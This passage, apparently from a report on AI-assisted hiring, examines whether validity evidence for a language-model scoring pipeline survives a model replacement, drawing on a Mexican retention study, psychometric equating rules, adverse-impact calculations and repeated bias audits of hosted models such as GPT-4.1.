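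Before using the questionnaire to screen applicants, each firm hired people in its usual way, had them answer the questions, and recorded who was still there after 90 days. This produced 8,119 applications with a known outcome. Because the firms had not yet used the answers to select anyone, the data largely avoid range restriction caused by the test itself.

The researchers had no access to the platform's own models, so they built a separate scoring model for each firm to predict retention from the answers. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a simple sum of points would miss. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who stayed above a randomly chosen person who left, where guessing gives 0.50. When they tested a model at its own firm, they used only applications it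 had not been trained on.

| Scoring model built at | Tested at Firm A | Tested at Firm B | Tested at Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.855 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| Firm B | 0.485 | 0.891 | 0.473 |
| Firm C | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.914 |

Each model ranked a stayer above a leaver at least 85 percent of the time at its own firm and did no better than chance at the others. Each row of the table tests transportability by applying one scoring model to different employers, while each column shows the effect of changing the model at one employer. At Firm A, for example, accuracy falls from 0.855 to 0.485 when Firm B's model replaces Firm A's own, although the 1,682 people, their answers and the 90-day outcome stay the same.

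The same questionnaire can support very accurate predictions with one scorer and none with another, because validity depends on how the scorer turns answers into a ranking. An employer that kept its application form, job and cutoff but replaced the model could in principle lose all of its predictive power without any visible failure, since applicants would still receive scores and some would still pass.

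Answers about collaboration mattered a good deal in all three firms' models, but the same answer could predict different outcomes at different firms. Among people with middling scores for emotional control, a higher score went with better retention at the clothing retailer and worse retention at the coffeehouse chain. Alidaee and colleagues shuffled the firm labels 500 times and rebuilt the models each time. None of the shuffled sets of models disagreed as much as the real ones, so the disagreement is not just noise from fitting models to limited data.

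The models' accuracy at home may be overstated. If scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to correlations with retention of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, while Schmitt and colleagues found an average of 0.25 for turnover across all kinds of predictors. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each answer a fixed weight, reached an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.58 on the same Mexican data. The researchers attribute the gap to complex relations between answers and retention. But people hired at the same site or in the same month may have answered alike and left at similar times, which would let a flexible model predict retention by identifying the group. The researchers divided applications at random within each outcome, not by site or date, so their test would not rule this out, though a trial on people hired later would. If the home figures are too high, the drop in accuracy at other firms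 is smaller than it looks, but the other firms' models would still be useless.

### Why the risk may be smaller for general-purpose models

The replacement scorer in this study, Firm B's model, was trained for a different goal. It learned to predict who stays at a coffeehouse chain, and nothing in its training would make it useful for truck drivers at Firm A. But when our support employer moves from one general-purpose language model to another, both models get the same prompt, with the same description of a good reply to an angry customer, and neither has learned another company's retention patterns. It would be surprising if their scores were unrelated.

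Older research on biodata gives a further reason to expect less damage. Psychologists long believed that the scoring key for a biodata questionnaire, the list of points for each answer, worked only at the company where it was developed. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, suspected that this was because keys were developed with data from one company, which can't show which questions predict performance only there. They developed a key for first-line supervisors with data from about 10,000 people in 39 organizations, and kept only the 41 of 128 questions that worked in all five groups of organizations.

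They then tested the key on about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organizations. The average corrected coefficient was 0.36, and they estimated that 90 percent of organizations would have a true coefficient of at least 0.26. The key also remained valid in data collected up to 11 years after the first development sample. Carlson, Scullen and colleagues (1999) found that even a key developed within a single organization predicted how fast managers rose in others, in a sample of 7,334 people from 24 organizations. The Mexican result is therefore an extreme case, possibly because its flexible models were trained on only a few thousand applications at each firm.

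The comparison with Rothstein's key is limited, however, because her team discarded every question that failed to predict performance in some group of employers. A language model may have learned from text about thousands of workplaces, but that does not replace checking its scores against job performance in any of them. Some pipelines are also closer to the Mexican case than they appear. An employer that has trained its model further on its own past hires, or revised the prompt until the old model's scores matched those hires' performance, has fitted the pipeline to one employer and one model.

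A less noticed result from Mexico may be a better guide to an ordinary replacement. Alidaee and colleagues split each firm's data in half at random and built a model on each half, using the same goal and method. The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.85, but their rankings of a separate pool of 172,242 applications correlated at only 0.38 to 0.45. At a correlation of about 0.4, fewer than half of the applicants in one model's top quarter would also be in the other's. Part of the disagreement comes from the smaller amount of data behind each model. Still, a replacement can evidently predict as well as the old model yet lead the employer to invite largely different people, and the employer might see no change in retention.

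### What field correlations can detect

A correlation between scores and outcomes in the field is the most direct evidence that the scores predict an outcome, but it applies only to people whose outcomes the employer has seen. Alidaee and colleagues calculate that applicants' predicted retention would be 21.8 percentage points higher, on average, at the firm whose model rates them best. They present this as the models' prediction, not as the effect of sending people elsewhere, because nobody observed the same applicant at two firms. Validity also depends on the outcome chosen, since a model that predicts who stays for 90 days may still be poor at predicting who does the job well.

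The losses in Mexico were also so large that they were obvious in a few thousand cases. Most employers would have to detect much smaller losses. Suppose a new model lowers our support employer's validity coefficient from 0.25 to 0.15. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop by comparing people hired under the old and new models, the employer would need about 1,450 hires under each, nearly ten times as many as in its original study. By the time it had hired that many people and knew how well they performed, the provider would probably have replaced the model again.

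Rescoring old applications requires far fewer hires, because both models score the same people and most of the chance variation cancels out. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9 among the employer's 150 original hires, those 150 are enough for the same 80 percent chance, but a lower correlation requires more. Even with enough hires, the records include no outcomes for applicants whom only the new model would invite.

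## Whether a replaced model is a new setting or a new test

Suppose a bank hires tellers with a pipeline much like our support employer's. In its validity study, scores correlated with later performance at r = 0.30. Then the provider retires the model and the bank switches to its successor. The branches, the tellers' work, the applicants, the prompt and the cutoff stay the same.

The bank wants to keep relying on its study. Personnel psychologists have separate rules for using a test in a new setting and for changing the test itself, and these rules require different evidence. So the bank has to work out which kind of change it has made.

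### Treating the new model as a new setting

Transport rules apply when the same test is used in a new setting. The hospital in our earlier example planned to use the insurer's clerical test unchanged, so it mainly had to show that its clerks did similar work to the insurer's. The bank has changed the test but not the setting. If it applied the same rules to its own study, it would compare the tellers' job with itself and find a perfect match.

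The bank could complete the required paperwork truthfully without mentioning the new model. Under section 15E of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, an employer that relies on someone else's criterion-related study should describe its own job, explain why the original criteria are relevant to it, compare its applicants with the original sample, and show that its use of the procedure fits the original findings. The employer must also include the original description of the procedure, but the agencies assumed that the procedure in use would be the same and did not require a comparison of the two.

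The similarity of the job doesn't show whether a replacement model's scores are valid. If the bank replaced the model with a program that returned random numbers between 0 and 100, the job would be as similar as before, but the scores would predict nothing.

The bank could still try to admit the new model under 7D, the rule on other variables that made the hospital consider unsupervised testing. But the similarity of the jobs would not help there, because the case would depend entirely on whether the new model's scores mean the same thing as the old model's.

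### Treating the pipeline as the test

The bank might answer that it validated the pipeline as a whole, not the model, which is one component. The guidelines partly support this view, because they define a selection procedure as "any measure, combination of measures, or procedure" that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. Employers also replace parts of their procedures all the time, and they don't repeat the validity study when an interviewer retires.

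This argument is good when the model has limited influence on the decision. Suppose the bank adds the model's score to an interview score of equal weight, and the two scores correlate at 0.3. If the new model's scores correlate at 0.9 with the old model's and at 0.3 with the interview, the old and new totals correlate at about 0.96. With more components, the totals would usually correlate even more strongly.

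In the bank's actual pipeline, though, the model produces the only score. The random-number program would also be just one component, surrounded by the same prompt, parser and cutoff. But if the bank rewrote its parser from scratch and the new one extracted the same number from every response, the old study would apply in full. The bank therefore has to judge a change by how much it alters the scores, rather than by how much of the pipeline stays the same.

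Lin reasons similarly about questionnaires that researchers give to language models. A questionnaire validated for people does not stay valid when a model answers it, even with the same questions, because a new respondent "changes what the score could mean". The bank has changed the scorer rather than the respondent, but the scores depend just as much on the scorer.

The guidelines' treatment of components does not help the bank's case either. The agencies seem to mean steps that can each affect who gets the job, such as a test or an interview, so the AI screening as a whole would be one component. If the full hiring process has adverse impact, the employer should have validity evidence for each component that contributes to that impact. A report on a criterion-related study should also describe the procedure completely, and a complete description would include the model.

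The bank can keep some of its evidence under either view. To support a claim of construct validity, the agencies want an employer to show that the procedure measures a characteristic and that the characteristic matters for performance. If the bank had editors rate the clarity of its hires' writing, and clearer writers turned out to be better tellers, that finding would not depend on any model. The bank would then need to show that the new model's scores track the clarity of writing. This division of the work is sensible by professional standards, but the agencies also ask for criterion-related evidence about the characteristic "as measured by the selection procedure", so the bank would need to link the new scores directly to performance.

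### Alternate forms and the conditions for equating

Test publishers have long worked with different versions of the same test. The Army Alpha, a US Army intelligence test from the First World War, came in several forms to prevent cheating, and its developers checked whether the forms were equally hard. Publishers now usually correct for differences in difficulty by equating. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that equating applies to forms built to the same specifications and given in the same way. If it succeeds, a user can treat a score on one form as if it came from the other.

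That is what the bank would like to do with its two models. Moses lists six requirements, which would mean the following for the bank:

| Requirement | Meaning for two models |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both reward the same qualities, in the same proportions |
| Same conditions of measurement | Instructions, layout, timing and scoring procedure are the same |
| Equal and high reliability | Both are very consistent, and equally so |
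| Equity | Applicants of any given ability have no reason to prefer one model |
| Population invariance | One conversion between old and new scores works for every group |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the same score |

A model replacement violates the requirement of equal conditions outright, because the bank has changed the scoring procedure. But Moses calls the requirements aspirational and does not expect real test forms to meet them perfectly, so it is more useful to ask how far the bank falls short of each.

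Two forms of a printed test measure the same construct because the publisher writes both to one plan, for example 15 questions on checking records and 10 on arithmetic. The bank's nearest equivalent to that plan is its prompt. An instruction to deduct 10 points for each wrong total leaves little room for interpretation, but one to reward a professional tone leaves a lot. The score may combine several qualities. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) points out that equating only requires two scores to measure the same dimension, even a complex one. But if the old model gave accuracy twice the weight of tone and the new one does the opposite, their scores measure different things, even though both models followed the prompt.

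Psychometricians disagree about whether equal reliability is necessary. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique of such lists, calls it more of a convenience than a requirement. But in a pipeline with a cutoff, a change in reliability changes applicants' chances of passing. Suppose the cutoff is 60 and an applicant would average 55 over many runs. If the old model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3, this applicant has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the new model's standard deviation is 6, the chance rises to 20 percent. For an applicant who would average 65, the chance falls from 95 to 80 percent.

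Weak applicants should therefore prefer the noisier model and strong applicants the steadier one, so the replacement also fails the equity requirement. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) treats equity as a tenet of equating more than a strict requirement. The underlying idea is that the same score should support the same conclusions about a person, whichever version produced it. If the errors in separate runs are independent, the bank can fix this failure by averaging four runs of the new model, which would bring its standard deviation back down to 3. Averaging would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

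Symmetry rules out using regression to predict each applicant's old score from the new one and then applying the old cutoff to the prediction. Regression pulls predictions toward the average. Suppose the old and new scores correlate at 0.9, and an employer's cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so that 6.7 percent of applicants used to pass. Only 4.8 percent would pass on predicted scores. To keep the pass rate, the employer would have to match the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores, or their whole distributions.

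When two tests measure different things, psychometricians can still link their scores in this way, but the linked scores are not interchangeable. They are comparable for a particular group of people, and the link may not hold for another group.

The simplest way to collect data for equating is to give both test forms to the same people. This is easy with models because the old and new models can score the same stored applications. Moses adds that the correlation between the two sets of scores provides a direct check on the construct and on reliability, if the conditions of measurement are the same.

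### How a lower score scale can create adverse impact

As the support employer's case showed, a uniform drop in scores can push the ratio of pass rates below four-fifths without changing anyone's rank. The bank's cutoff is 60. Scores average 65 in one group of applicants and 62 in another, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The pass rates are 69.1 and 57.9 percent, a ratio of 0.84. If the new model scores everyone five points lower, the pass rates fall to 50.0 and 38.2 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.76.

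Equating would solve the problem here. The bank could lower its cutoff to 55, and exactly the same people would pass as before. It would only need to notice the shift, but it could easily miss it if it checked only the correlation between old and new scores, because that correlation is perfect.

Suppose instead that the new model scores the first group five points lower and the second group eight points lower. If the groups are the same size, the average drop is 6.5 points, so the bank lowers its cutoff to 53.5. Now 74.2 percent of the first group and 52.0 percent of the second pass, a ratio of 0.70. Cutoffs of 55 for the first group and 52 for the second would offset the drops, but US law has barred employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex since 1991.

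This is a failure of population invariance. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measuring it by the root-mean-square difference between each group's conversion and the conversion for all groups combined. Here, each group's conversion differs from the combined one by 1.5 points, so the measure is 1.5 points. That difference matters even on a 100-point scale because many applicants are close to the cutoff.

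The difference shows that no single conversion makes the new scores equivalent to the old ones. The bank would need performance data to find out which model is wrong. The old model may have overrated the second group, or the new one may penalize a writing style that is irrelevant to the job.

### New raters and separate parts of a pipeline

The comparison with a new human rater is closer than the one with a new test form, but a new model usually affects far more scores than a new recruiter does. Suppose 20 recruiters at the bank each score the same number of applications. If one leaves and the replacement marks five points lower, the average score falls by a quarter of a point. If the bank instead replaces its model with one that marks five points lower, every score falls by five points.

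A study with 20 recruiters also gives some evidence about trained recruiters in general, because it shows how much their scores vary. The bank's study covered only one model, so it is more like a study of a single recruiter who scored every application and then left.

The agencies said that in a validity study, employers should keep records of the rating each rater gave to each person. The equivalent for a pipeline is to store the exact model version with every score.

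Employers can train a new recruiter with the old scoring guide, but they may have written their prompt to suit a particular model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends refining a prompt on one set of examples that people have coded, then testing the final version on a separate set. This protects against a prompt that works only on the examples used to write it. The result applies only to that combination of prompt and model, so the bank should repeat at least the final test after replacing the model.

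Prompts and models can interact so strongly that they cannot be validated separately. Suppose the old model has a coefficient of 0.20 with a long prompt and 0.30 with a short one, and the new model has a coefficient of 0.30 with the long prompt. Each change alone adds 0.10, so an employer that makes both might expect 0.40. But if the new model depends on the detail in the long prompt, its coefficient with the short one could be only 0.20, the same as the old model's with the long prompt.

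Synthetic validity combines evidence about parts of a job, so it does not solve this problem, but it can help if a pipeline scores those parts separately. Suppose a bank uses one model to mark a cash-counting exercise and another to mark a reply to a customer. If the bank replaces only the second model, its evidence that the cash exercise predicts accurate cash handling still applies. It can gather new evidence about the replies and recalculate the estimate for the whole job.

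### Why agreement with the old scores is not enough

Even close agreement with the old model, the most obvious defense of a new one, leaves the new model's validity uncertain. In the support employer's case, old and new scores correlated at 0.9, which still left a wide range of possible validity coefficients for the new scores. That range depends on q, the correlation between old and new scores, and r, the old scores' correlation with performance.

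Put all three measures in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split the new score and performance into a part that the old score predicts and a remainder:

new score = q × old score + e

performance = r × old score + u

Neither remainder correlates with the old score. Since the new score has a variance of 1 and the predictable part accounts for q², e has a variance of 1 − q². In the same way, u has a variance of 1 − r². The correlation between the new score and performance is therefore rq plus the covariance of e and u. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the new validity coefficient must lie within

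rq ± √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

For the bank, r is 0.30. If q is 0.90, the new coefficient can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. The whole range is positive only if r² + q² is greater than 1, which here requires a q above about 0.954. The combined model and interview score, whose old and new versions correlated at 0.96, would be just above that threshold if its original coefficient was also 0.30. A weaker original validity requires closer agreement, so with r = 0.15, q would have to exceed 0.989.

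Both correlations must also come from the same people, and the bank knows r only for those it hired. If q is 0.90 among all applicants, but the old scores of those hired vary only half as much, q among those hired is about 0.72. The possible range for the people hired then widens to between −0.45 and 0.88.

A defender of the new model can fairly reply that the extremes are far-fetched. For validity to fall to −0.15, the differences between the new model's scores and the old one's would have to correlate perfectly with worse performance, once the old scores are taken into account. If p is the correlation between e and u, the new coefficient is about 0.27 + 0.42p. When the differences are unrelated to performance, p is zero and validity is rq, or 0.27.

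The new coefficient is 0.27 if the new model copies the old scores and adds noise, but it can be higher. In the ideal case in equating, both models measure the same quality equally well, each with its own random errors, and the new coefficient is 0.30, the same as the old one. In that case p is about 0.07, because the new model corrects some of the old model's errors while adding its own.

The danger is that the models differ systematically. Suppose e mainly reflects a preference for formal language, and formality correlates at −0.2 with performance because customers find formal tellers cold. The new model's correlation with performance would then fall to about 0.18. The bank would still see a correlation of 0.90 between the two models' scores, the same as if e were noise.

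To justify treating the differences as harmless, the bank can start by examining the applications on which the models disagree most. If the new model consistently gives more points for length, formality or a certain kind of work history, the difference is not random. Experienced supervisors could also read these applications without seeing the scores and judge which are better. If their judgments match each model's about equally often and they find no pattern, it becomes more plausible that the differences are harmless.

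Performance data are stronger evidence because the bank can use them to estimate p. With 150 hires, the estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.16. If q is 0.90 among those hires and r and q are treated as known, the margin for the new coefficient is about ±0.07. The bank would still have to rely on its interpretation of the disagreements for the applicants it turned away.

Even harmless differences change individual outcomes. If scores follow bell curves, q is 0.90 and the bank sets each model's cutoff so that half of all applicants pass, about 14 percent of applicants get a different decision from the new model. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 72 lose an interview and 72 gain one. The bank may hire equally good tellers with either model, but it cannot tell a rejected applicant that the choice of model made no difference.

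### Whether evidence can attach to a model family

If every new model needs its own evidence, a provider may release models faster than an employer can validate them. It would be more convenient to validate a model family, the successive models that a provider releases under one name, and apply that evidence to each new version. Psychologists generalize about clerical tests in a similar way, without studying each test at each employer.

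Facchini argues for something similar in audits of bias. A flaw may belong to one model, or a whole class of models may share it because their developers trained them on similar data. An audit of one model no longer applies once the provider changes that model, but a shared bias can persist, so Facchini recommends auditing the class. In the repeated tests behind this proposal, one bias kept its direction across models but changed in size. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are consistent with it but don't independently test it.

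A bias found in models from five providers is not specific to one provider's model family. If the models all learned it from similar text, the bank should expect it in any model, and staying with the same provider offers no particular protection.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores carry over between generations of the same model family. They ran three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all open-weight families, on five sets of 200 questions about truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simplified simulation with no real change. Nearly half of the changes were declines. Qwen's score on one social bias test rose from 40.7 to 65.0 percent and then fell to 43.0.

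Two models from different families at the same generation differed by 8.7 points on average, calculated from the scores that Fan and colleagues report. That is barely more than the average difference between a model and its own successor, so on these tests, models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families. Mistral was an exception, with an average change of only 3.7 points between generations, compared with 11.3 for Qwen.

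The models were small, some successors were larger than their predecessors, and most of the tests were modified versions of the originals. The study also didn't directly test how models score job applications, and two models that answer social questions differently might still score applications similarly. But it gives employers little reason to assume that results for one model generalize to others in its family. They would have to show this for the family and task in question.

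This is harder to show than it seems, because successive versions are not independent samples. Suppose the bank rescores the same 150 hires with five versions and gets a coefficient near 0.30 each time, with a standard error of about 0.075. Averaging five independent studies would reduce the standard error to 0.033. If the versions' scores correlate at 0.9, it falls only to about 0.07, because any sampling error in those 150 hires affects all five results. Treating the five results as independent would be pseudoreplication, which Lin warns against in research that uses related outputs of a model as separate observations.

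Studying different hires with each version would remove that problem, but the versions would still have much in common, such as training data and methods. These similarities make the next version more predictable as long as the provider keeps the same approach, but the bank can learn little from them about what happens when the approach changes. Providers also don't choose changes at random. They may retrain a model because customers or auditors complained about how the last one behaved.

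A few versions support only a loose prediction about the next one, even on generous assumptions. Suppose three versions have true validity coefficients of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33, and the bank knows these exactly. If versions were independent draws from a bell curve, the 95 percent prediction interval for the next version's coefficient would run from about 0.15 to 0.45. The bank could expect the next model to have some validity, but perhaps only half as much as the current one.

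A model family's history is more useful for deciding what to test. If three versions in a row gave extra points for long answers, the bank should first check whether the fourth does too. The cutoff, the ratio of pass rates and the validity coefficient all depend on how large such effects are, so the bank needs to calculate them using scores from the model it is about to use.

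## Experiments that repeat the same audit at different dates

Researchers measure how much a hosted model's output changes over time by sending it a fixed set of prompts, sending them again weeks or months later, and comparing the answers. Because answers also vary from run to run, researchers need a noise baseline, which is the difference between two runs made so close together that the model has probably not changed.

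### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks ranging from medical exam questions to writing code. In one task, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps, so its average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4. It called nearly 99 percent of the numbers composite, and half of them were, so it got about half right.

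Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can keep a capability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The early version of the study they were answering had tested only primes, so they tried 500 composite numbers without small factors. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Neither version was really checking for divisors, so in their view OpenAI had changed which answer GPT-4 guessed without changing its mathematical ability.

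Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the 84.0 percent comes from this fuller test. But they drew the numbers at random, so most were easy to recognize as composite. A program that called a number composite if it ended in 5 or an even digit, and prime otherwise, would also score about 84 percent. The added numbers therefore don't rule out the critics' explanation. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say whether either model is getting better or worse in general.

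For an employer, a change in behavior can do as much damage as a loss of capability. In June, a pipeline that passed every number GPT-4 called prime would have passed only about 1 percent of the numbers it was given. The critics made the same point about software built on GPT-4, which can break even when the model still has the capability the software needs. The distinction matters more when repairing the pipeline, because a new prompt may restore a behavior but not a lost capability.

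The experiment also shows that a prompt's effect can depend on the model version. The instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March and by almost nothing in June. It lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 0.9 points in March and raised it by 15.8 in June. Someone who had tuned a prompt for GPT-3.5 in March would have left the instruction out and missed the gain in June.

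Little of this is due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that the same version gave a different answer when asked again at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. On a second arithmetic task, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June.

However, the two versions had separate names, and a customer could choose between them. The study therefore shows what can happen when an employer moves to a successor, not what happens when a model changes but keeps its name. *ChatLog* (2023) comes closer to the second case because it followed ChatGPT month by month. ChatGPT's score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. Its performance was fairly stable from April to May and shifted again between June and July. These steps suggest separate updates rather than gradual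 drift. On a test of recognizing emotions, the score rose from 24.9 in June to 28.9 in July and fell to 25.1 in September, so testing only in June and September would have shown almost no change.

### A venture-screening audit at three dates

Facchini repeated a much larger audit on a task closer to hiring. Each prompt asked the model to act as a venture capitalist, described a startup with an AI language-learning tool, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Within each study, the pitch stayed fixed and only the founder varied. Names and pronouns signaled one of two genders and six origins. The founder had studied at a prestigious university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). With three names for each combination of gender and origin, there were 216 founders (2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3). Each model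 judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

The first wave, on September 14, 2025, covered four models. Facchini ran a second wave with six models on September 14, 2026, and a third on October 18 and 19, 2026, with six models on six different pitches. The three waves total 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The audit measures bias but cannot test predictive validity, because the founders are fictional and nobody can check whether the models backed the right ones. Facchini also does not claim that a premium for an elite degree is unfair. The experiment can show how long a measurement of a model's decisions stays accurate. If something as simple as the effect of a university's name changes, an employer has little reason to assume that a validity coefficient stays the same.

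### The same identifier a year later

Study 1 compares the two waves for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the only original model that kept its identifier, which is pinned to the version of April 14, 2025. Facchini expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The third column comes from the October run, which used the same pitch.

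| Effect on the amount invested in a founder | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
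| University in China, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Taken together, the nine effects differ between the first two waves (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005), but which ones changed is less clear. Nine separate tests would carry roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive, so Facchini corrects the p-values for the number of tests. The corrected p-value for the elite premium is 0.029 if every call counts as an observation. But the calls to GPT-4.1 used only 36 names, 150 times each, and repeating a name makes the estimate for that name more precise without revealing much about founders with other names. When Facchini treats the names as the sample, the corrected p-value for the elite premium rises to 0.585, and none of the nine changes is significant.

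The effects may still have changed, because even before the correction, the test by names had only a 35 to 59 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.20 in the effect of a founder's origin. Facchini also ran equivalence tests, which can show that a change is smaller than a chosen margin. They ruled out a change of 0.20 for five of the nine effects, including the elite premium, and a change of 0.10 for none. The joint result is the main evidence of a change, but it also calls for some caution because joint tests of this type tend to find too many differences when there are few names.

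The elite premium is based on only three pairs of universities. It fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros, and about 97 percent of that fall came from the gap between Harvard and Utah, which shrank from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. The British and Chinese gaps barely changed. This breakdown was exploratory, but it suggests that "the elite premium declined" may be too general a description.

To see how the decline would affect decisions, suppose a fund backed the quarter of founders to whom the model assigned the most money, half the founders had elite degrees, and the amounts followed bell curves. Founders from other universities would be funded at 55 percent of the rate for founders with elite degrees if d were 0.47, and at 62 percent if d were 0.37. A 2025 audit's finding that the model favors elite degrees would therefore still be correct a year later, but its 55 percent estimate would be out of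 date.

The cause is unknown. Facchini had saved the prompts, and the two sets match character for character. But the 2025 responses don't record which model produced them, and no billing record survives for GPT-4.1, so the only evidence that the calls went to GPT-4.1 is the program that sent them. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or put a different model behind the name, but no dated announcement supports either explanation.

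### What a second run five weeks later adds

Facchini's October run is the noise baseline. GPT-4.1's elite premium had changed by 0.10 over a year but changed by only 0.01 over those five weeks, a ratio of about ten to one. That ratio overstates the evidence because the five-week difference happened to be unusually small. Sampling error alone would typically make two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.03, which would have given a ratio of three or four. For the effects of female, Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so those changes could easily be ordinary variation.

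Other models were less steady. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October, a change that remained significant after correction even with names as the sample. In euros, the gap rose from about 37,000 to 71,000. In the October run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the other four-fifths took 18, so Anthropic may have been serving the model in two different ways. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but the drop was not significant with names as the sample. Its premium had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run, so Facchini reads the drop as instability rather than drift. The DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no change that remained significant after correction.

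One model's results can change more in five weeks than another's do in a year. An employer therefore can't use one model's noise baseline for another, and a single repeat doesn't give a good baseline. Facchini repeated the audit only once per model and so can't tell whether Claude's results had changed lastingly or were just unusual that day. Several runs on different days, before any suspected change, would have distinguished the two.

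### Successor models and different pitches

Study 2 compares the four original models with the successors that their providers offered in September 2026. The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs, including the October repeats, but its size varied.

| Provider | d, original | d, successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
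| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The two measures often give different results. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but shrank in euros, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from 106,000 euros to 39,000 euros with the successor model. With OpenAI's models, the premium stayed about the same in standard deviations and nearly doubled in euros. A fund that ranks founders and backs the top quarter should look at the standardized figure, while one that pays out the amount the model recommends should look at the euros. An audit that reports only one measure may miss the change that affects its user.

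DeepSeek's new model favored elite founders less in the amounts it awarded but more in the decision whether to fund them. Among funded founders, the elite advantage fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement, but the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. The overall rates imply that the old model funded about 62 percent of elite founders and 56 percent of the others, a ratio of 0.89, and the new one about 91 and 57 percent, a ratio of 0.63. If education were a protected characteristic, the old model would have passed the four-fifths rule and the new one would have failed it.

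In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differ between the original model and its successor. Facchini ran only OpenAI's two models on the same day. The other three comparisons use a 2025 run of the original and a 2026 run of the successor, so the differences may also reflect a year of serving changes. For OpenAI, the change in the elite premium on its own is not significant after correction. For DeepSeek it is, but the two runs were a year apart.

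Study 3 tests whether the premium depended on the language-learning pitch. Six models also judged founders with startups in delivery logistics, bookkeeping, energy monitoring, physiotherapy and second-hand children's clothes. The premium held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the largest premium across the six pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. By comparison, GPT-4.1's premium fell by a factor of less than 1.3 over the year. A change of pitch can therefore matter more than a year of updates, which is a reason to repeat an audit on a range of cases. However, the models received the pitches in the same fixed order, so some of the variation could be due to change during the run.

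### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini derives the advice to audit whole classes of models from a broader theory. The theory distinguishes flaws of one model from biases shared by a class, and models whose changes are controlled by the organization accountable for them from models that someone else controls. When a bias is shared and a provider controls the model, the theory predicts that the bias will persist after the evidence about any single model no longer applies, and that neither the organization nor its regulator can see when that happens. The organization is then accountable for a model it doesn't control, and its evidence may be about a model no longer in use. The alternative to auditing the class is to hold the provider accountable.

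Facchini also names results that would count against the theory: a bias that disappeared in the successors, successors with the same effects as their originals, or providers required to announce changes in advance. None of these occurred. But the first two waves came before the theory, and the experiments cover only one of the four combinations of its two distinctions. The claim that the bias persists was also easy to confirm, because Facchini chose the elite premium partly for being large and present in all the models, and the hypothesis required only that it stay positive. Study 3 is a somewhat harder test, since Facchini fixed the predicted direction before collecting its data.

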